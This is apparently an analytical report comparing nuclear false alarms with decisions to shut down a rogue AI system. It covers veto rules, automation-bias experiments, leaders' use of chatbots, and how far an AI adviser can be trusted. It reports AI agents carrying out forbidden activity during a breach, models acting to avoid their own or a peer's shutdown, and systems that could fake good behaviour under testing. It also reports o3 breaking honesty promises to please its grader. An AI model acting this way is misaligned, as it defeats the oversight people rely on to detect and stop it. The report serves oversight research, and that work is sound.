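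Miles goes too far when he writes that Perroots changed his mind because of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and not because of new facts about Soviet actions. The intercepted order to the air army in Poland was also new to Perroots. The other evidence on this side has limits too. The generals spoke years later, and few officers like to admit that they panicked. East German and Czechoslovak officials might not have known what worried a small group in Moscow. A confidential Soviet military journal complained in February 1984 that NATO's recent exercises were hard to tell from preparations for a real attack, though that too may have been partly for effect.

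The Board's case also has weak points. It relied heavily on Gordievsky and other secret sources, and much of the evidence on the alert is still not public. In a report published by the National Security Archive, the CIA admits that it did not know how much of the scare was real fear and how much was created or used by parts of the Soviet state for their own purposes. Some Soviet air units clearly prepared for more than a routine exercise, but there is much less evidence that anyone with the power to order an attack came close to doing so.

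Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. His agencies had not yet settled whether the fear was real. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later remembered him as more dismissive, tending to see the fear as either strange or fake. But a private reassurance could have mattered a great deal if the fear was real, with little risk if it was fake.

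## Do the nuclear lessons hold when the drastic act is to switch a machine off?

Petrov and Perroots acted safely by holding back. Kennedy largely did the same, though he imposed a blockade. Brookings concludes from these cases that people acted more sensibly than the doctrine of their day prescribed, and that an AI system trained on that doctrine would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert during Able Archer. On this view, the danger is that a machine's advice pushes a leader into a drastic act.

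When an AI system is out of control, the drastic act of switching it off may be the safe one. A leader who waits leaves the system running, so the adviser's worst mistake would be a missed alarm. The Hugging Face breach followed a missed alarm, though it was people who missed it, not an AI adviser. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed until an alert on 19 July. In 1979 nobody told Carter about the false warning while it was happening, which did no harm because there were no missiles. At OpenAI, a similar gap in what leaders knew let the agents run for two more weeks. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that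 the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### Launching and shutting down compared

| | Launching nuclear weapons | Shutting down an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The missiles stay in their silos, and enough would probably survive a real attack for later retaliation | The system keeps running and may keep doing harm |
| Cost of acting wrongly | Possibly a nuclear war | Loss of a service, which could endanger lives if hospitals or power supplies depend on it |
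| Reversibility | None | Usually good for a temporary shutdown, though harm during the outage may be permanent |
| Time to decide | About half an hour in a missile attack; days in Cuba | Unknown, perhaps minutes or weeks |
| Who owns the means | The government | Mostly private companies, possibly in several countries |
| Stake of the source of advice | Sensors have none, though the officers who interpret them may | An AI adviser might, if it is the system in question or depends on it; the company that sells it certainly does |

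Time helped Kennedy because he could still attack later. Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban crisis came up in the frantic early days, before Kennedy's group discarded them. An official facing a rogue AI also needs time to check the facts, but the system can spread in the meantime. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The official may therefore have to restrict the system first to gain time to think.

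Waiting may also be the irreversible choice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain, though perhaps with heavy losses, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. An official cannot be sure during a bounded incident that it will stay bounded.

The nuclear false alarms offer no good parallel to an adviser with a stake in the decision. The sunlight that probably fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 did not change when Petrov's crew looked more closely, whereas an AI system could behave differently under scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deceiving people and acting to avoid shutdown.

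### Errors of action and errors of inaction

Engineers who analyse hazards treat intervening needlessly and failing to intervene as separate errors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to a hypothetical AI system that scans conversations for bomb threats. In that example, the person in charge could fail to take a faulty system out of operation, act too late, or introduce new faults by altering a system that was working.

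Cold War leaders made errors of inaction too, but these rarely hurt them. American intelligence missed the nuclear warheads in Cuba in 1962 and most of the Soviet air alert in 1983. Neither failure led to disaster, because the leaders held back for other reasons. An official who knew as little about a rogue AI would leave it running, which could be disastrous.

People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Language models can show it too. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to. In the other, the friend will do it unless told to stop. If a model answers "no" when asked whether to give each instruction, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the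 second, so the model's answers favor inaction regardless of the outcome.

The models did this in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. Between two sizes of Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. The least passive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a different problem, choosing to act in both versions 23% of the time. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed. The average rate of omission bias was 30% on the selected dilemmas and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. All eight models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*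 reports that the models leaned towards inaction more than the people did.

Neither study asked about shutting down an AI system, but the paired questions show why the default matters. An adviser with a strong omission bias will say no if officials ask whether to stop a running system. It will also say no if a shutdown is due to begin in half an hour and they ask whether to cancel it. In both cases, it recommends the default that someone wrote into the procedure before the emergency.

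### What extra vetoes do

Giving several people a veto makes a wrongful launch less likely, and it makes a necessary shutdown less likely for the same reason. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that an organisation that requires more approvals for its projects accepts fewer bad ones but also rejects more good ones. He calls an additional required approval a "second hurdle", and he calls it a "second chance" when either of two managers can approve a project.

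Suppose three officials judge independently whether to shut down an AI system. Each would support a necessary shutdown nine times in ten and a needless one two times in ten.

| Rule | Chance of ordering a necessary shutdown | Chance of ordering a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 73% | 1% |
| Any two must agree | 97% | 10% |
| Any one can order it | 99.9% | 49% |

With nuclear weapons, the first rule looks attractive because a country that fails to launch at once can usually still retaliate. With a rogue AI, the same rule would leave the system running in more than a quarter of real emergencies. In Sah's model, the best rule requires fewer approvals when the proposals are better on average, counting both how often they are right and how much is at stake. Officials should therefore need fewer signatures if missing a real emergency would be much worse than shutting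 down a harmless system.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same problem among well-meaning people who make honest mistakes. If any one of them can launch a harmful project, somebody will eventually overrate it and go ahead. In one example, four people each have about a 16% chance of misjudging the project, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The same calculation applies when each person can block a useful project. If four officials each had a veto and a 16% chance of wrongly opposing a shutdown, they would block it about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person with a veto should imagine being the only objector and ask whether the objection still seems right given that everyone else has judged otherwise.

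In the popular story of the submarine B-59, which Nautilus repeats, Arkhipov's veto prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo. One officer with the same power over a shutdown could block the only response that would work. The designers of the American missile force recognized a similar problem, so they made two of a squadron's five crews enough to launch its missiles. Shutdown plans may contain vetoes that nobody intended. The Kill Switch bill would let one cabinet secretary give the order, but cutting off a rogue agent from the network could still require action by many private firms, any of which might refuse.

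The percentages in the table also depend on the officials judging independently. If all three follow the same AI briefing, they will be right or wrong together. Under any of the rules, a necessary shutdown would then go ahead nine times in ten and a needless shutdown two times in ten, so the extra officials would add nothing.

### Acting on weaker evidence

People can usually reverse a temporary shutdown, so they can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than a launch would require. Under the 30-minute rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive an alert must pause a training run or test unless they can show that the alert is false. This resembles launch on warning, since people act before they have confirmed the danger. Such a rule would be reckless for missiles, but it is sensible here because staff can restart a test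 the next day.

Pauses still have drawbacks. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Those pauses mainly delayed the company's own research. But power and water operators are adopting AI for forecasting, fault detection and cyber defence, according to *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, and infrastructure analysts think losing it during a heat wave could lead to longer outages. Stopping such a system requires better evidence than pausing research does, or a narrower measure that keeps the essential functions running.

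Early action also has a better chance of working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while an AI system is still confined to data centres. But too many needless pauses would teach staff to distrust AI alarms. Distrust of their equipment helped protect Soviet officers against false alarms, but it would make staff slower to stop a dangerous AI system.

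### Lessons that carry over

Leaders need independent evidence in both kinds of emergency. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. The monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity, which helps. But the first public warning of the breach came from its victim, Hugging Face, on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. A hospital or a bank that reports strange intrusions could give leaders independent evidence in an AI emergency, as the radars did in the nuclear alert of 1979.

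Officers must also be free to doubt a machine, but that doubt now has to extend to reports that nothing is wrong. Petrov held back because he distrusted a machine that reported an attack, whereas an official who distrusts a machine that reports no danger may have to act. This is harder because no alarm prompts anyone to check. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, warns that automation bias can leave the person nominally in charge without real control.

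Rehearsed options matter at least as much for a shutdown as for a nuclear crisis. Kennedy discovered late that his staff had done no work on the missile trade he wanted. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for treating a loss of control as an emergency, and they want AI developers to hold regular exercises. A plan for a partial shutdown would give an official an option between doing nothing and cutting off every user, much as the blockade gave Kennedy an alternative to bombing.

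### A history without failures

Nuclear history may make restraint look more reliable than it was. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no accidental war, so historians have no failures to compare with the successes. Ten nuclear emergencies that all ended peacefully would not prove that each was fairly safe. Even if each had carried a one-in-four chance of war, there would have been about a 6% chance that all ten ended peacefully.

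The false alarms are also limited as evidence because every officer who doubted the warning was bound to be right when no attack was under way. No Cold War officer had to assess a real missile attack on his own country, so nobody knows how many of the doubters would have dismissed that too. The record is therefore much better evidence about false alarms than about missed threats, and missed threats are the greater worry with a rogue AI.

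It is unclear how to count the cases. Hellman, in a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), observes that nuclear crises come in degrees, whereas a reactor's cooling pump either works or fails. Witnesses also disagree about what happened on the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962 and when Yeltsin became involved in the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence about controlling nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Acheson attributed the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis to "plain dumb luck", but he had wanted to bomb the missiles and had little reason to credit Kennedy's judgement.

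### Is nuclear history a poor guide to AI?

Researchers often use nuclear history to think about AI, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that the two technologies are very different and that an agency modelled on the international nuclear inspectorate would suit AI poorly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list three differences: private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* argues that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, which would be a serious mistake when officials have many partial measures available.

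Fujimoto and Benz still use the nuclear comparison, partly because it offers the longest record of hostile powers building trust when the stakes were very high. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that history provides lessons but no blueprints. The essay also argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, in reply to critics who say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and doesn't exist for AI.

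Much of this dispute is about treaties and inspections, and the critics give good reasons not to copy nuclear institutions or launch rules. Their objections are weaker against evidence about how people respond to warnings, because an officer with a misleading display has similar problems whether the display concerns missiles or software.

A more damaging objection is that a missile attack is unusually clear, because the warheads either land or don't within about half an hour. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs for a loss of control, and an official who dismisses one may wait months to learn whether that was a mistake. The KGB's open-ended search for signs of war is a better model for that situation than Petrov's alarm.

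## How much do leaders use AI advice, and how readily do people defer to it?

Several heads of government have said publicly that they consult AI, and the US military has given about 3 million people access to chatbots. There is much less public evidence about what they do with the answers. Researchers have tried to answer part of this question with experiments that measure how often people change a decision on a machine's advice.

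### Presidents and prime ministers

In August 2025, Sweden's then prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often" for a second opinion. His questions included what others had done and whether to think "the complete opposite" (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). After critics objected, a spokesperson said he put no sensitive information into the tools (UNN, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*). That rule would limit how much he could use them in an emergency, when many important facts are likely to be secret.

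South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further in October 2026. He published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. His office told reporters that he had used Gemini to check legal facts and had not let it make a government decision (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). An opposition politician, Na Kyung-won, then asked Gemini about the same issue and got a warning that Lee's legal justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. That may be right, but chatbots can also give different answers to the same question.

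Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This could happen even if everything the AI said were true. A leader who dreads the disruption a shutdown would cause might ask an AI adviser about the drawbacks, receive a long and accurate list, and feel that an impartial expert had agreed.

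Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he used AI but would not explain how. Officials gave Time magazine a more detailed account, which Goddard (2026) quotes in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. In December 2025, Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office and spent hours questioning Grok, Musk's chatbot. Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

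Euronews raised the question in its headline, *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026), but no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The prediction that crowds would celebrate was also a safe one, since they could have done so even if only a minority of Venezuelans were pleased. But a president who concludes from it that a chatbot is ingenious may trust the chatbot more the next time, on a question where it has much less information.

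Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House in late October to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots. They also asked for a closed briefing on how the president uses AI and whether outside companies can read the conversations. An official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. Unless such records become public, outsiders cannot tell whether a leader consulted a chatbot before a decision or what it answered.

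Nobody has reported that any of these leaders used AI to make a decision within hours. Kristersson described using it for general policy work, Lee's office described using it for legal research, and Trump reportedly asked it about Maduro weeks before the raid.

### AI in military headquarters

The Pentagon offers chatbots to its staff through its GenAI.mil platform. At the start of September 2026, it added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini and opened them to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The new ChatGPT service is for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week that month (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million count as "power users"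 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These figures show how familiar the tools have become, but they don't separate clerks who rewrite emails from planners who compare courses of action.

Specialised systems are closer to commanders' decisions. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American command for the Middle East reportedly relied heavily on Maven. Information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

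Other armies use similar tools. Ukraine's Delta system combines battlefield data, and Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review a target from Lavender were probably wrong. They think the way Israel used the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. They also write that most military decision-support systems are still in development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force with AI support from campaign planning to strikes, so it partly describes planned rather than current use.

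There is little public information about AI in nuclear command. Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command among the areas where militaries are developing or fielding AI, but describe no particular system. Shanahan's worry about AI in the surrounding intelligence systems applies even if no nuclear command centre uses AI, and an incident at sea in 2026 showed why.

### The Chinese ship and the standard report

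During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The account in Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, allows a reconstruction of how the error spread:

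1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated, aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
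5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed people and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One said the episode "almost started a war", which is hard to judge from outside. The description of the report's format is more useful here. An officer might have asked what the answer was based on if it had plainly come from a chatbot, but the usual layout gave no sign that it had.

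Officials caught the error by checking the data behind the summary, as officers had done with the false attack display in 1979. They had a strong reason to check because they were about to board a Chinese ship. If the chatbot had instead judged a dangerous cargo harmless, the analyst would probably have written no report, and nobody would have had a reason to check. Similarly, an AI tool that wrongly classed a rogue agent's activity as routine could keep leaders from hearing about it.

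Staff and software also filter a leader's options. If an aide asks an AI adviser for ways to contain a rogue system and passes on the best three, the leader never sees the rest. The KGB's VRYAN score was an extreme case of this filtering. Kennedy noticed that his staff had neglected the missile trade only because he had already thought of it. A leader with little technical knowledge probably wouldn't notice if a briefing left out an option such as cancelling an agent's credentials.

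Checks on this kind of filtering are uneven. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). He still thought AI could determine which targets to hit, if people were confident that the violence would go only where they intended.

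### Pilots, the public and West Point cadets

Much of the early research on automation bias involved pilots or simulated flying. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants did a flight task with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, they missed it more often than participants who had only the instruments. Participants with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were always accurate. Psychologists call missing an event in this way an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission.

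Overlooking a rogue agent because a monitor raised no alert is an error of omission. The main national security experiments test for errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so they cover only part of the problem.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

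Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they switched after AI advice depended on how much they already knew about AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
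| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background switched most often. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. But the differences are modest, and the percentages come from a fitted curve. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined 0-to-1 scale, so the figure for the most knowledgeable people is based on relatively few of them. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was sometimes right, and the table shows how much the AI influenced people whether or not that influence was harmful.

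Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference.

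This result is encouraging because many of these cadets will become officers who brief commanders. But West Point's training may not be the reason for the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background but acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

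Horowitz and Kahn considered the general public a reasonable sample partly because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior staff. The results are better evidence about the analysts who prepare a leader's briefing than about the leader.

### A simulated launch against North Korea

A small survey experiment by an undergraduate tested a decision closer to a leader's. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, but with the power to attack. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, they had a minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

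In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested no great danger. Participants with an AI adviser also saw an assessment, supposedly from a model trained on military data, that put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Share who ordered a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser with a good record in the first four crises | 31.4% |
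| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The AI adviser with the good record more than tripled the rate of nuclear strikes, but the groups were small. The percentages fit 11 people out of 35 launching in that group, and 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44 in the other two, so the main result depends on about eight extra people choosing to launch. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and the experiment used only one crisis scenario. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants might have followed any confident adviser with a good record.

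The experiment also put two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' place. Without an AI adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a reliable one, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten. Current models may behave very differently, but the result suggests that when an official asks one AI system to check another, the second may simply defer to the first.

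None of these experiments tested a head of government or involved a decision about whether to shut down an AI system. The national security experiments tested whether bad advice would make people change their answer or launch an attack, but not whether it would keep them from acting.

### Why people defer

The best-supported explanation for people's deference is the adviser's good record. In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This deference is partly reasonable. If an adviser is right 99 times out of 100, an official who checks everything will usually find nothing wrong and will have less time for other work.

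An AI adviser's record on ordinary days may be weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency. A monitor that correctly reported "no loss of control" on a thousand quiet days would have the same record as a program that printed that message every morning without checking anything. Officials would learn much more from how the monitor performed on real or simulated incidents.

Time pressure makes checking harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine less time with a more obscured picture, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from time pressure. The North Korean experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because everybody had the same short deadline.

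People may also defer because they fear blame for overruling an AI adviser. If the adviser recommends leaving a system on, an official who wrongly shuts it down has both ignored advice and caused an outage, while one who wrongly leaves it on can point to the adviser. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, may also soften criticism of the official who leaves it on. Both considerations therefore favour leaving the system on. They conflict if the adviser recommends a shutdown, because following the advice then means taking a drastic step.

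This explanation is plausible but has less direct evidence. The people in the aircraft experiments had no careers at stake, and the cadets earned a small course bonus just for finishing the survey. Real officials would have more to lose, especially if their conversations with AI become official records, as Raskin and Garcia want. Those records would show when a leader overruled the AI, but also when a leader followed it without asking any questions, and the risk of being seen to do that might encourage more checking.

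People can lose skills when a machine does the work, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

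A crisis staff could lose skill in a similar way. If 20 people with Maven can do work that once took 2,000, an army has little reason to keep training the other 1,980. If officers then stopped trusting the software, few people could do the work by hand. Leaders rarely practise for this kind of emergency, so they probably have less skill to lose than their staffs.

A chatbot can also argue its case, whereas the advisers in the aircraft experiments gave only a short recommendation. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Judging a live emergency is different from forming a political opinion, and an experienced official may be harder to persuade. But an official with an hour to decide could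 not check every claim in a long, detailed argument against a shutdown.

### When people reject good advice

People sometimes make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Soldiers relied too much on automation in 2003, when failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the soldiers normally left the automatic settings on.

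The cadet study does not clearly show how common algorithm aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of rounds for both the cadets and the public, which would make it far more common than automation bias. But they counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch answers. The number of rounds in their analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

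Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey is better evidence that people sometimes prefer human advice. Participants switched their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. A leader who is sceptical of chatbots may therefore accept a chatbot's conclusion when a trusted member of staff presents it, much as officers at first accepted the report on the Chinese ship.

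Experience can reduce deference too. In the North Korean experiment, one obvious mistake by the AI returned the launch rate to about the level of the group with no adviser. Exercises that include such failures might make officials more careful. But the AI gave only bad advice in the test crisis, so the experiment cannot show whether these participants had become better at judging its advice or had stopped listening to it, in which case they might also have ignored a correct warning.

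## Can an AI adviser be trusted on whether to shut down AI?

How much an official should trust an AI adviser about a shutdown depends on the adviser's connection to the system under suspicion. The adviser could be that system itself, a copy of it, a closely related model, a rival company's model, or a simple tool unconnected to it.

| Adviser | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect system | An AI agent reports on its own activity | It has a stake in the outcome and may control the evidence |
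| A copy or close relative | Another instance of the same model, or the same company's next model | It may share the suspect's flaws or protect it |
| A rival company's model | One developer's chatbot reviews another developer's agent | It may flatter the official or share biases common to most models |
| A simple tool with no link | A meter that counts the data leaving a building | It makes ordinary errors and cannot explain what it measures |

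The suspect system often has the fullest record of what it has been doing, so staff will be tempted to ask it for advice. But a system pursuing a goal cannot reach it once it is switched off, so it has a stake in the answer even if it feels nothing like fear. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect themselves or another model from shutdown without being told to.

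An adviser that is a copy of the suspect AI has the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. A closely related model has different weights but may have learned the same tendencies in training. Officials may not know that their adviser is related to the suspect AI, since products with different names can run on the same licensed model.

A rival developer's model is less likely to have the same specific fault, but that developer might gain if a competitor's system were shut down, which is a reason to be wary when the model recommends a shutdown. A network traffic meter's readings aren't biased by self-interest or flattery, but they can't distinguish a theft of data from a large backup.

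False data can defeat all four. If a rogue agent writes the logs, even a sound rival model that reads them will find nothing wrong. The meter is less vulnerable only if it sits on a cable the agent cannot control.

### How much a reassurance is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is compromised, meaning that it is working against its operators. The official asks the system for a report on itself, and the report is reassuring. A compromised system would send a reassuring report 90% of the time. A sound one would do so 95% of the time, because it occasionally raises a false alarm. In 1,000 such cases:

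- 200 systems are compromised, and 180 of them send a reassuring report.
- 800 systems are sound, and 760 of them send a reassuring report.

Of the 940 reassuring reports, 180 come from compromised systems, which is about 19%. The official has learned almost nothing.

Suppose the official wrongly assumes that a compromised system would reassure only 10% of the time. The official then expects 20 reassuring reports from compromised systems instead of 180, and puts the chance of a problem at 20 in 780, or about 3%. Both calculations use Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds before the report by the ratio of the two reassurance rates. When compromised and sound systems would reassure at nearly the same rate, that ratio is close to one and the report barely changes the odds.

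The mistake can determine whether the system stays on. If leaving a compromised system running would be nine times as harmful as a needless shutdown, the official should order the shutdown whenever the chance of a problem is above 10%. That means shutting the system down at 19% but leaving it on at 3%. Without the report, the official would still put the chance at 20% and would order the shutdown.

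More reassurance of the same kind doesn't help much. Ten copies that always agree leave the chance that the system is compromised at 19%. Ten unrelated advisers of the same poor quality, all reassuring, would lower it only to 13%. A single normal reading from a crude traffic meter that misses half of all compromised systems and wrongly flags a tenth of sound ones would lower it slightly more, to 12%. A warning from the suspect system would be more informative than its reassurance, because it would raise the chance from 20% to 33%.

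The hardest number to estimate is how often a compromised AI system would reassure leaders that no shutdown is needed. An official might estimate it from the system's behaviour in tests, but a system that behaves well when it is likely to be checked could do very well in tests and still give false reassurance in an emergency.

### Answers that please the grader

Developers train models partly with a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever earns a high score. It behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and present a way to measure it.

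The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor to be honest or break it to finish the job.

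| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had received no safety training, most of the other tests involved coding, and o3 is far behind the best models of late 2026. But a newer model's better score on such a test would be hard to interpret, because the model might recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and then siding with the user.

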